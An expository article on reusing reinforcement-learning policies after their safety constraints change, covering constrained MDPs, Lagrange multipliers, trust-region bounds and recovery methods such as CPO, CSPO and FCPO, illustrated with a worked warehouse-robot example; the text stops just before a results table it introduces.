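# Constraint-mismatched policies: reusing a learned policy when its safety constraints have changed

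## Reusing a policy when its safety constraints have changed

Reinforcement learning trains software to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. It produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Engineers often train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some undesired behaviour, such as collisions or hard braking, within a limit. They may later want to reuse the policy where the limit or the undesired behaviour is different. The policy is then constraint-mismatched. It may violate the new constraints, or it may satisfy them but earn less reward than it safely could.

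*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies*, a project page, illustrates the problem with a person learning to drive from two instructors, a former racing driver and a former school-bus driver. The learner will drive unsafely if they copy the racing driver and inefficiently if they copy the bus driver. Both instructors know a lot about handling a car that the learner can use, but neither formed their habits under the rules the learner has to follow.

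The term "constraint-mismatched" comes from *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, which Tsung-Yen Yang, Justinian Rosca, Karthik Narasimhan and Peter Ramadge first circulated in 2020 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. They studied how to learn from an existing policy that need not satisfy the constraints of the new task, and noted that earlier methods often assumed it did. Researchers variously call the existing policy a baseline, guide, teacher, prior or reference. It may come from a hand-written heuristic, an earlier application, a teacher or recordings of people doing the task.

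People reuse policies mainly because training is expensive. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, took ten months to train, and its developers carried the network across each change of code and environment because starting again would have been too expensive. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, trained for more than a month, and repeating the run would cost several million dollars. In these projects the software or the game changed, rather than the safety constraints, so they show why people reuse policies but not whether reuse is safe. A second reason for reuse is safety. An agent that learns from scratch finds out what is dangerous by doing it, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses existing policies to avoid harmful trial and error on real machines.

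### Reward, cost and the limit

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the usual reference. At each step t the system is in some state s_t and the policy π picks an action a_t. The environment returns a reward R(s_t, a_t) and, separately, a cost C(s_t, a_t), and the system moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. Two totals describe the policy:

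J_R(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

J_C(π) = E[C(s₀, a₀) + γC(s₁, a₁) + γ²C(s₂, a₂) + …]

The task is to maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ h_C, which means finding the policy that earns the most reward on average among those whose average total cost does not exceed the cost limit h_C. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100, so a cost limit is hard to interpret without knowing γ.

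A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) allows for several costs, each with its own limit, and defines the feasible set as the policies that satisfy every limit. The problem is feasible if that set contains at least one policy.

Cost is kept separate from reward because, if training used a single score with a fixed penalty subtracted for each collision, enough extra reward could always outweigh another collision. A limit on cost prevents that trade-off beyond a set point. The limit applies to average cost, however, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 50 in the tenth averages 5 and satisfies a limit of 5.

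Three further tools recur in almost every method for adapting an old policy. The first, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For action probabilities p and q, it is the sum over all actions of p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)). If the old policy brakes half the time in some situation and the new one brakes nine times in ten, the divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.37, and that of the old from the new is about 0.51, so the direction matters. If the new policy gives any probability to an action the old one never takes, its divergence from the old policy is infinite. Yang and colleagues measure the new policy's distance from the old one by summing this divergence along the path the new policy follows.

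A trust region is a cap on how far a single update may move the policy, usually an upper bound δ on the average KL divergence between the policies before and after the update. The cap is needed because the learner estimates reward and cost from data gathered under the current policy, and those estimates become unreliable as the new policy moves away from it. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one such update can overshoot the cost limit, and the bound tightens as δ shrinks. The centre of a trust region moves with every update, whereas an old policy used as a reference stays fixed.

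The Lagrange multiplier, written λ, sets how heavily the learner penalises cost. The learner maximises reward minus λ times cost and adjusts λ during training. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026), λ changes at the end of each episode by a small step size times the difference between that episode's cost and the limit, and never falls below zero. It therefore rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. At the optimum, λ equals the extra reward that raising the cost limit by one unit would bring. Because this value depends on the limit, a λ learned under a limit of 25 is generally too low for a limit of 5.

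### Three ways for a constraint to change

The simplest mismatch is a new limit on the same cost. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that different deployments may impose different cost limits, while most methods that learn from a fixed dataset train for one limit chosen beforehand. If engineers have measured the old policy's J_C, they only need to compare it with the new h_C. The feasible sets are also nested, so every policy that satisfies a limit of 5 satisfies a limit of 25. Loosening the limit therefore never makes a feasible policy infeasible, though it may leave the policy more cautious than necessary.

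A new cost function is harder to handle because it changes what counts as undesired. Girstl and colleagues mention a robot that moves to a different position, power plants that join or leave a grid, and a workforce whose members or skills change. In their own test maze, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 0.01 for every step, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside marked cells, with a limit of 5. If someone moves the marked cells, the maze, the goal and the limit stay the same, but a route that used to incur no cost may now pass through marked cells. Earlier measurements of J_C no longer apply, and neither does the nesting, so the old policy may do better or worse than before.

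This case is hard to fix quickly because a network that predicts future cost normally learns where the policy will take the system together with the cost of being there. Only the cost has changed, but the network doesn't separate the two, so it has to relearn both.

The requirement can also change form. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven common forms. The CMDP limits average total cost, so low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones. They cannot do so under a rule that applies to every step, such as one requiring each step's cost to stay below a threshold with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues observe that rules which must hold with certainty usually increase safety but reduce reward.

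An intermediate constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during a run. When the cost is the number of steps in unsafe states, the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected cost, so a policy that keeps the expected cost below δ also keeps that probability below δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact. In a run of T + 1 steps, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe state. Without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so keeping its average at or below zero keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below δ.

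The reverse does not hold. A policy that enters an unsafe region in one run out of a hundred and then stays there for 50 steps has a 0.01 probability of becoming unsafe and an expected 0.5 unsafe steps per run. With δ = 0.05, it satisfies the limit on probability, but its average is ten times the limit on expected unsafe steps. Replacing the first limit with the second may therefore rule out an old policy that is acceptable.

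The gap is widest when the new requirement forbids the system from ever entering an unsafe state. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that, where costs cannot be negative, this requires J_C(π) = 0, because any positive limit permits some violations. An old policy that met a small positive limit for years may still fail this requirement.

### Changed dynamics and changed rewards

A policy can also break a constraint that has not changed. J_C is an average over what happens when the policy runs, so it depends on the environment's dynamics (how states follow one another) as well as on the cost function. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that train in a simulator and then work in reality, where the reward, cost and limit are the same and only the dynamics differ. It shows that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the gap between simulated and real dynamics,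 so a policy can meet the limit in simulation but exceed it on the real robot. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) also lists environments that drift over time and adversarial attacks as causes of mismatch. One of its examples of a constrained task is a search-and-rescue drone that has to return before its battery runs out. A headwind missing from the simulator could make the drone break that rule.

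Changed dynamics and changed constraints call for different remedies. When the dynamics change, the engineer does not know exactly how the world will respond, so the natural remedy is a safety margin. With a constraint mismatch, the new rule is usually known, and the difficulty is getting the old policy to meet it with little extra work. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) treats nearly the opposite case, in which the policy moves to a task with different dynamics and must still respect the safety rule of its original task.

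The reward can also change. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a teacher policy learns basic driving without the rewards of the final task and then guides a student that does receive them. If only the reward changes, the old policy's expected cost and feasibility stay the same, but it may earn little reward. In practice, these changes often occur together. Yang and colleagues illustrate their problem with a person driving an unfamiliar vehicle, and such a vehicle also responds differently to the wheel.

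### Where the old policy starts

Once the new constraint is fixed, the expected cost J_C(π_B) of the old policy π_B can fall into one of three ranges. If it exceeds h_C, as with the racing driver, the policy violates the constraint unless it is changed. If it is near zero, as with the bus driver, the policy is feasible but probably earns less reward than it could. It can also be close to h_C. Yang and colleagues built old policies of all three kinds to test their method.

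Old policies are often deliberately more cautious than they need to be. Those that Wendl and colleagues rely on, for example, must satisfy the constraint under every model of the environment that the available data leave plausible. The learner falls back on them when its own next action looks too risky. An old policy whose cost is already close to the limit may still need work because its reward can be poor, and a change that raises reward can easily push the cost over the limit.

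None of the three positions shows how useful the old policy is as a source of skill. A policy that never drives the car out of the garage has a cost of zero, but it has no driving skill to reuse. In a car-racing game, Yang and colleagues used an old policy they had trained on a person's recorded play, and it earned too little reward to solve the task.

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Some retrain under the new constraint with a standard constrained learner, such as the constrained policy optimization of Achiam and colleagues. Yang and colleagues prefer to keep the old policy as a guide during learning, but let the new policy move away from it when reward or cost requires. Bai and colleagues prepare for the change in advance by training a single policy that takes the cost limit as an input, so it can meet a new limit at deployment without further training (zero-shot adaptation).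 Others set hard limits on the policy itself. Anisimov and colleagues move each update of the network's parameters to the nearest point in a region they have proved safe. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the parameters frozen and reweights the policy's actions according to how much of the safety budget remains.

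## What a mismatch does to feasibility and reward

A single decision shows most of what can happen when a policy is reused under a new constraint. Suppose a warehouse robot chooses once between two ways of making a delivery. "Fast" earns a reward of 10 and incurs a cost of 4, where the cost counts near misses with workers. "Slow" earns a reward of 4 and incurs a cost of 1. The policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing fast. Its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is 1 + 3p.

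Under a cost limit of 3, the best policy has p = 2/3 and earns 8. If the limit drops to 2, this policy exceeds it by 1. The best feasible policy now has p = 1/3 and earns 6, so the tighter limit reduces reward by 2 even with perfect retraining.

In the opposite case, a policy trained under a cost limit of 2 is reused where the limit is 3. It is feasible there, but it earns a reward of 6 when 8 is available. This avoidable loss of 2 is harder to notice than an overshoot. Measuring the old policy's cost reveals an overshoot, but no measurement of the old policy alone shows how much reward a better one would earn.

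If the cost limit is below 1, no policy is feasible, because even a robot that always goes slowly has a cost of 1. More training can't help, so someone has to raise the limit or give the robot a safer option.

### Reward as a function of the limit

Let V(h) be the best reward available under a cost limit h. In the example, V(h) = 2 + 2h for limits between 1 and 4, because each extra unit of limit lets p rise by a third, which adds 2 to the reward. Above 4, the robot can always go fast, so V stays at 10.

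Longer problems follow the same general pattern. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) prove that the best reward in a discounted CMDP never falls as the limits loosen, and that it is a concave function of the limits, so each further unit of loosening adds no more reward than the one before. They set the best reward to minus infinity where no policy is feasible.

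Most of the proof is a coin-toss argument. Suppose a fair coin toss at the start of the run chooses between two policies, each the best for its own limit. The expected cost and expected reward are then halfway between those of the two policies. This random choice meets the halfway limit, so the best reward at that limit must be at least as high as the average of the two policies' rewards.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) shows that a policy with no memory of the coin can do equally well. The proof uses occupation measures, which record the discounted share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these shares. The set of achievable occupation measures is convex, so a single policy can achieve any mixture of two achievable ones.

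With only two actions, V is a straight line until it levels off. Adding a third action, "medium", with a reward of 8 and a cost of 2, puts a bend in the line. V now rises by 4 as the limit goes from 1 to 2, but by only 1 for each unit from 2 to 4. Cutting the limit from 3 to 2 lowers the best reward from 9 to 8, while cutting it from 2 to 1 lowers the best reward from 8 to 4. An engineer who used the first cut to predict the effect of the second would expect a loss of 1 instead of 4.

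### The multiplier as a price

A learner can use this slope through the Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost. For the two-action robot, fast is then worth 10 − 4λ and slow is worth 4 − λ. The two are equal at λ = 2, which is also the slope of V.

For any λ ≥ 0, the largest value of reward − λ(cost − h) that any policy can reach is at least V(h), the best reward under the constraint. This is because the best feasible policy has a cost of at most h, so the λ term never lowers its value below its reward. With h = 2, the largest value is 10 at λ = 0, 8 at λ = 1, 6 at λ = 2 and 7 at λ = 3. The lowest of these upper bounds is 6, which equals V(2). Strong duality means that the lowest bound equals the best reward, or equivalently that the duality gap is zero.

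Strong duality for CMDPs is an old result. Altman showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the linear programs for the problem and its dual have the same optimal value under suitable conditions. Theorem 3.7 of Altman's 1999 book gives strong duality for finite horizons, according to *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026). Paternain and colleagues extended the result to continuous states and actions. Expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, so the standard theorem for convex problems doesn't apply directly, and their proof uses the concavity of V instead.

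Paternain and colleagues' theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. They therefore assume that the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state. The error in the occupation measure is then at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The duality gap is almost zero if the network is flexible enough, but a longer horizon requires a closer match.

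Ding and colleagues prove that λ is a valid multiplier exactly when it is a slope of V at that limit. Where V has a corner, a range of slopes is valid. With the medium action, V has a corner at a limit of 2, and any λ from 1 to 4 is valid there. Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies the same interpretation to constrained reinforcement learning. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies it to an AI agent that answers questions from a knowledge graph, where the multiplier on the token budget is the accuracy gained per extra token.

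The multiplier λ from the old training run gives a bound on the reward lost or gained under a new limit. Because V is concave, it never rises above the line with slope λ through its value at the old limit. Tightening the limit by one unit therefore lowers V by at least λ, and loosening it by one unit raises V by at most λ. With three actions and an old limit of 3, λ is 1, so tightening the limit to 1 must lower V by at least 2. The actual drop is 5, which shows that this lower bound can be a poor estimate of the loss.

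The value of λ also doesn't determine the policy. At λ = 2, fast and slow score the same for the two-action robot, so every p from 0 to 1 scores equally well, although only p = 1/3 is best under a limit of 2. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as it can in another. The best policy picks each of its two available moves with probability 1/2, but no fixed weighting of the rewards can ensure that an agent learns to meet the requirement.

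They prove that a learner can still satisfy the constraints over a long run if it keeps adjusting λ and acting on the current value, but it can't stop at an arbitrary moment and keep the policy it has. In the robot example, fast is always the best choice when λ is slightly under 2 and slow is always the best choice when λ is slightly over 2, so the right average comes from switching between them. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the same swing in deep reinforcement learning, with unsafe behaviour while the multiplier is small and excessive caution once it is large. An old policy saved from such a run may be one extreme of the swing, so its measured cost is better evidence than the limit it trained under.

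### Where the price stops working

Paternain and colleagues assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to keep every cost strictly below its limit. At a limit of exactly 1, the condition fails because the robot's only feasible policy has a cost equal to the limit. The duality gap is still zero in this small problem, but any λ of 2 or more is now a valid multiplier. At a limit of 0.5, a learner that raises λ whenever cost exceeds the limit will raise it forever, since cost never drops below 1. If λ keeps rising while cost stays flat, the new limit may therefore be impossible to meet.

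The condition always fails when the system must never enter an unsafe state, because the limit is then zero and no policy can get below it. In that case, the theorem does not guarantee that a finite penalty will enforce the rule.

Lagrange multipliers can also fail when the constraint changes form. Suppose the robot's limit of 3 now applies to every delivery instead of the average. The old policy with p = 2/3 breaks the new rule in two deliveries out of three, though its average cost hasn't changed. The only feasible policy is to go slowly every time, which earns 4 instead of 8. The best possible reward is 4 for any per-delivery limit from 1 to just below 4, and 10 for any limit of 4 or more. Its slope is zero on either side of the jump, so the slope doesn't show how much reward a slightly higher limit could add.

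*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* proves the same ordering for its own problem, where the best value under a hard budget is never higher than under an equal budget in expectation. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which the duality gap is strictly positive, so no multiplier makes the dual value equal the best constrained reward. One action gives a reward of 4 at no cost and ends the run. The other gives a reward of 8, has a cost of 0.5 and lets the run continue. The limit of 0.4 applies to the peak cost of a run, whereas a CMDP would limit the expected total.

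### A different cost function

So far the cost of each action has stayed the same. Now suppose the warehouse stops counting near misses and instead counts the minutes the robot blocks an aisle. The fast action blocks it for 0 minutes, the slow action blocks it for 3, and the limit is 1. The expected cost is now 3(1 − p).

The new rule reverses the safety ranking of the two old policies. The one with p = 1/3, which was more cautious by the old measure, has a new cost of 2 and violates the limit. The one with p = 2/3 has a new cost of exactly 1 and complies. An engineer who picked the policy with the best record on near misses would therefore have picked the one that violates the new rule. If the new rule replaces the old one, the best policy is to go fast every time, with a cost of 0 and a reward of 10, so the compliant old policy forgoes 2 of reward.

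If an old limit of 2 still applies alongside the new rule, no policy is feasible. The old limit requires p to be at most 1/3, and the new one requires it to be at least 2/3. The two costs always add up to 4, so no policy can satisfy two limits that add up to 3. Each rule is easy to satisfy alone, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the conflict.

Ding and colleagues propose a way to choose which limit to relax. The designer sets a penalty for relaxing each limit, and the learner chooses the policy and the relaxations together to maximize reward minus the total penalty. At the solution, relaxing a limit slightly further would add as much penalty as reward, so that limit's multiplier equals its marginal penalty.

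In the robot's case, suppose that relaxing either limit by r units incurs a penalty of r². The best choice is then to raise the near-miss limit from 2 to 3 and leave the aisle limit alone, which restores p = 2/3. If the penalty is ten times as high, the best choice is to raise the near-miss limit by 0.55 and the aisle limit by 0.45. The method is useful for negotiable limits, such as budgets shared among users, which is one of the applications Ding and colleagues give. For a limit that protects people, the result depends heavily on a penalty that someone had to choose, and the learner will allow more near misses whenever the reward exceeds that penalty.

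### When every policy near the old one is infeasible

Many methods keep the new policy close to the old one, to preserve its skill. The danger is that every policy within the permitted distance may violate the new constraint. Take p = 2/3 as the old policy again, with near misses as the cost. The KL divergence of a policy with p = 1/3 from the old one is

(1/3) log((1/3)/(2/3)) + (2/3) log((2/3)/(1/3)) = (1/3) log 2 ≈ 0.231.

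Policies with an even lower p are further from the old policy, so under a limit of 2, a region of radius less than 0.231 around the old policy contains no feasible policy. With a radius of 0.1, the lowest cost the robot can reach is about 2.35. The table gives the distance for other limits.

| New limit | Old policy's overshoot | Best p | Best reward | Divergence from old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
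| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 8 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 7 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.231 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1/6 | 5 | 0.533 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.099 |

The reward falls by the same amount in each row, but the distance grows roughly with the square of the overshoot, so a radius that is large enough for a small change of limit can be far too small for a change twice as large. The smallest workable radius also depends on the horizon. Yang and colleagues sum the discounted divergence along the path, so if the robot faced the same choice at every step with γ = 0.99, the smallest workable radius under the corresponding limit would be 23.1 instead of 0.231.

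Yang and colleagues illustrate this situation with an old policy outside the feasible set, and they widen the region around that policy during training until it overlaps the feasible set. A trust region instead avoids the problem because its centre moves with each update. With a cap of 0.01 on each update, the robot can get from p = 2/3 to p = 1/3 in about five updates, though only the last policy is feasible.

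Sometimes no radius is large enough to include a feasible policy. With the medium action available and a limit of 3, the best policy chooses medium and fast half the time each and never chooses slow. If the limit drops to 1.5, even always choosing medium exceeds it, so every feasible policy must sometimes choose slow and therefore has infinite divergence from the old one. Yang and colleagues mention a practical form of this problem, in which a learner that starts from a policy with very little randomness may never explore.

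Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, identify when a small adjustment is enough. In a finite CMDP with one constraint, some optimal policy chooses a single action in every state except one, where it randomizes between two. Within a range of limits, engineers can make this policy optimal for a new limit by changing only the probability in that state. For the three-action robot, the range is 2 to 4. A limit of 2.5 only requires choosing medium more often and fast less often, while a limit of 1.5 requires a different pair of actions.

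This helps reuse, but only if the old policy is optimal and there is a way to find the state in question. Zadorojniy and Shwartz also warn that a policy close to an optimal one may not be optimal for the cost it incurs, and that the better policy may be quite different from both. They rule this out only for changes that keep to actions the old policy already used.

### How distance limits the change in cost

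The converse question is how much the cost can change when a policy moves a given distance. Achiam and colleagues answer it with the cost advantage A_C(s, a). This is the extra total cost of taking action a once in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy all along. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, their bound is

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) + √2 γ ε √D/(1 − γ)².

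The expectation E is taken over states the old policy visits and actions the new policy would choose there. D is the average KL divergence of the new policy from the old over those states. ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions in each state.

The first term is the loss the change would cause if the new policy visited the same states as the old one, so engineers can estimate it from old data. The second term accounts for the new policy reaching other states, about which the old data may contain little information.

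In the one-step example γ is 0, so the second term vanishes. The old policy's cost is 3, which gives fast an advantage of +1 and slow an advantage of −2. A policy with p = 1/3 has an expected advantage of (1/3)(1) + (2/3)(−2) = −1, which equals the real change in cost.

The second term grows quickly as the horizon lengthens. The factor multiplying ε√D is about 127 at γ = 0.9, 14,000 at γ = 0.99 and 1.4 million at γ = 0.999. If the robot repeats its choice at every step with γ = 0.99, the old policy has a total cost of 300 and the new one 200. The first term is −100, which is the actual change in cost. Since ε is 1, the second term is about 14,000 × √0.231, or 6,700. The bound therefore allows the cost to rise by about 6,600, even though the highest possible total cost is 400.

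The bound is informative only for very small policy changes. In the repeated problem, it can guarantee a fall in cost only if p changes by less than about half a percentage point. Moving p from 2/3 to 1/3 with that guarantee at every update would take more than sixty updates. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is steep when γ is close to 1 and that the guaranteed steps may be too small to be practical. Their algorithm therefore replaces the penalty with a trust region, which gives a weaker guarantee. With a cap of δ = 0.01 on the divergence, the worst-case overshoot at γ = 0.99 is about 1,400ε.

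The earlier bounds degenerate as γ approaches 1, a problem that later papers address. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) gives a bound that approaches a meaningful limit instead. *ACPO* (2023) derives a separate bound for problems that limit the long-run average cost per step.

Some of the looseness is unavoidable, because small differences in action can have large effects over a long run. Suppose a robot works beside a pit that it can't climb out of, and each step in the pit costs 1. With γ = 0.99, a policy that steps into the pit with probability 0.001 per step has an expected total cost of about 9. Raising the probability to 0.01 raises the cost to about 50, although the KL divergence between the two policies is only 0.014 per decision. In the repeated delivery choice, a much larger divergence of 0.231 lowered the cost by a third. Because a divergence that is harmless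 in one environment can be disastrous in another, knowing it doesn't replace measuring the new policy's cost.

The bound also doesn't directly give the smallest distance a policy must move to become feasible. Yang and colleagues rearrange it to estimate that distance, and use the result to justify widening the region around the old policy in proportion to the square of the overshoot. Their derivation drops the first term, which is generally not zero when the actions come from the new policy. Without that term, the inequality would require 0 to be at least 1 for the one-step robot. The squared rule matches the table, where doubling the overshoot from 0.5 to 1 roughly quadruples the distance. But it is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee that the widened region contains a feasible policy.

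## Retraining the old policy under the new constraint

The simplest way to adapt an old policy is to load its network into a standard constrained learner, enter the new cost function or limit, and continue training. The network already has skills, such as steering or balancing, that a new one would have to learn by trial and error. The learner represents the constraint only as a cost function and a limit, so changing either requires no new algorithm.

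Retraining uses the old policy only as a starting point. Yang and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps pulling the learner toward the old policy. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) criticize this approach in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* because its results depend on how well the old policy performs. Without that pull, the learner can move away from the old policy's faults. The best policy under the new constraint is the same wherever training begins, but the starting point affects how long the learner takes to find it and how often it breaks the constraint along the way.

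### Raising the penalty until the policy complies

Many constrained learners update the Lagrange multiplier as Girstl and colleagues do:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − h_C)),

where α is a step size. The update uses only the current overshoot, so it works in the same way for an old policy as for a new one.

The weakness of this method is that it takes time to enforce the new limit. Suppose the two-action warehouse robot starts with its old policy, p = 2/3, and the limit is now 2, with λ starting at 0 and α = 0.1. Cost carries no penalty at first, so the learner makes the robot go fast more often, and its cost rises from 3 toward 4. Fast remains the better choice until λ reaches 2. The overshoot is between 1 and 2, so each update adds between 0.1 and 0.2 to λ, and reaching 2 takes ten to twenty updates. Throughout, the robot exceeds the limit by at least as much as it did under the old policy.

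Starting with a high λ avoids this but can reduce reward. When Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 in their simplest environments, the policies met the constraint, but some earned substantially less reward.

They also found that a suitable λ can suddenly become too low. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone. It roughly met the constraint until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than λ could. An old policy that can already run would cause this problem from the first update.

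### Constrained policy optimization and its recovery step

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, avoids the delay by computing a new multiplier from scratch at every update. Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters, g and b the gradients of reward and cost, c = J_C − h_C the current overshoot, and H a matrix that approximates the KL divergence for small changes. CPO solves

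maximize gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The first condition requires the predicted new cost to meet the limit, and the second keeps the update inside the trust region. The most that one update can lower the predicted cost is √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b). If the overshoot is larger than this, no update meets both conditions, and CPO takes a recovery step instead:

Δ = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b.

This step spends the whole trust region on lowering cost and ignores reward. A line search then shortens it if necessary.

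With δ = 0.01, the robot needs about five updates. The first four are recovery steps, and only the fifth can optimize for reward again. Unlike the multiplier method, CPO lowers the cost from the first update.

Achiam and colleagues designed the recovery step for a learner that exceeds the limit because of approximation error. The guaranteed form of their update is certain to have a solution only if the starting policy is feasible, so the guarantee doesn't cover an old policy that violates the new limit.

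The recovery step can also reduce reward more than necessary. The robot has only one parameter, so it can lower its cost only by going fast less often. A large network can usually lower cost in many ways, some of which preserve more reward than others. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore adds the reward gradient to the recovery step.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts recovery to a constraint on unusually high-cost runs. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit on average cost, the algorithm lowers the average as far as it can. Once one does, the algorithm works on a second condition, which also accounts for how much cost varies. It returns to maximizing reward only when the trust region contains a policy that meets both conditions. None of these three kinds of update guarantees that the policy satisfies the original constraint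 on high-cost runs.

### Faster recovery from a violation

CSPO, by Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a correction that acts as soon as the cost exceeds the limit. To first order, the shortest parameter change that removes an overshoot c is −c b/‖b‖². For the robot, c is 1 and b is 3, so p should fall by 1/3, which is exactly the change required.

CSPO aims for only a fraction f of this change because the gradient is an estimate. In effect, it replaces λ with λ + f c/‖b‖² during a violation. The correction is weaker where cost is very sensitive to the parameters, so the policy is less likely to jump far past the limit. The correction disappears once the policy complies, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

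The reward can still outweigh the correction. Belouadah and colleagues prove that an update lowers the cost when the overshoot is above a threshold, which shrinks as f grows. Below that threshold, any further reduction may depend on λ. They used f = 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, but suggest setting f to the overshoot divided by the limit, capped at 1, as another option. An old policy with a cost of 30 under a limit of 20 would then start with f = 0.5.

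They compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. CSPO's average cost met the limit in all nine, and in the four navigation tasks it earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it earned about 2,008, while another method earned 2,871 within the limit. In three tasks, they separated recoveries by the sensitivity of the cost. CSPO took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 training epochs to recover where sensitivity was low and 5.3 to 7.5 where it was high. It preserved at least 99% of the reward on average.

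FCPO, the algorithm of Sun and colleagues, can start from any policy without a separate recovery step because it replaces the hard cost constraint with a penalty of σ times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. The best policy stays the same if σ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. For the robot under a limit of 2, σ = 3 gives the correct policy, p = 1/3, but with σ = 1 the robot goes fast every time.

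With a large enough σ, an idealized version of the algorithm provably never increases the violation, whatever policy it starts from. The practical version, like CPO's, uses a trust region and has a weaker guarantee. It met a cost limit of 25 in six of eight tasks, while CPO met it in four. In the other two tasks, the practical version's average costs were 29.8 and 31.4. Values of σ from 5 to 40 gave similar results.

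These experiments are evidence that the algorithms can control cost during training, but they don't start from policies trained under an earlier constraint. An old policy may start much further over the limit than a learner that has just exceeded it.

### Why a cautious policy can stay cautious

An old policy that is too cautious should be easier to retrain. If the robot starts with p = 1/3 and λ = 2, and the limit is now 3, its cost is 1 below the limit. The first update lowers λ to 1.9, which makes fast the better choice, and the learner can raise p without breaking the constraint.

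This works because the example gives the learner the exact reward and cost of both actions. A real learner must estimate them and may never try an action that it wrongly expects to have a high cost. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) used CPO to train a simulated robot hand to turn a pen without dropping it. As they lowered the cost limit, the hand became more cautious, and at a limit of 0.01 it learned not to move. They attribute this to penalties early in training, which discourage the exploration that would correct a pessimistic estimate.

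Resetting the network might help, but it also erases what the agent has learned about danger. In a separate test by Mani and colleagues, an agent with resets failed far more often during training than one without them, and its performance did not improve significantly.

The most detailed study of a stuck policy is *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which first trains a policy offline, from a fixed dataset, and then continues online, by letting it act in the environment. The source of the data changes but the safety requirement does not, so this is not a constraint mismatch. Some of the mechanisms are the same, though, because the online learner inherits a policy, value estimates (networks that predict how much reward and cost will follow an action) and sometimes a multiplier, which may not suit its new situation.

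The main example is BallCircle, in which a simulated ball earns reward for circling and incurs a cost for leaving a permitted zone. The cost limit was 20, and the offline policy earned 166 at a cost of 11. A "warm start", which continued training with the old policy and value estimates, had lost two-thirds of that reward after 100 online updates, earning 55 at a cost of 0. After 500 updates it earned 177, still less than the 242 earned by a policy trained from scratch.

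However, the warm start was much safer early on. After 100 updates, the policy trained from scratch had a cost of 89, more than four times the limit. The table gives the final reward and cost in six tasks, all with a cost limit of 20. Marvel is Chen and colleagues' own method.

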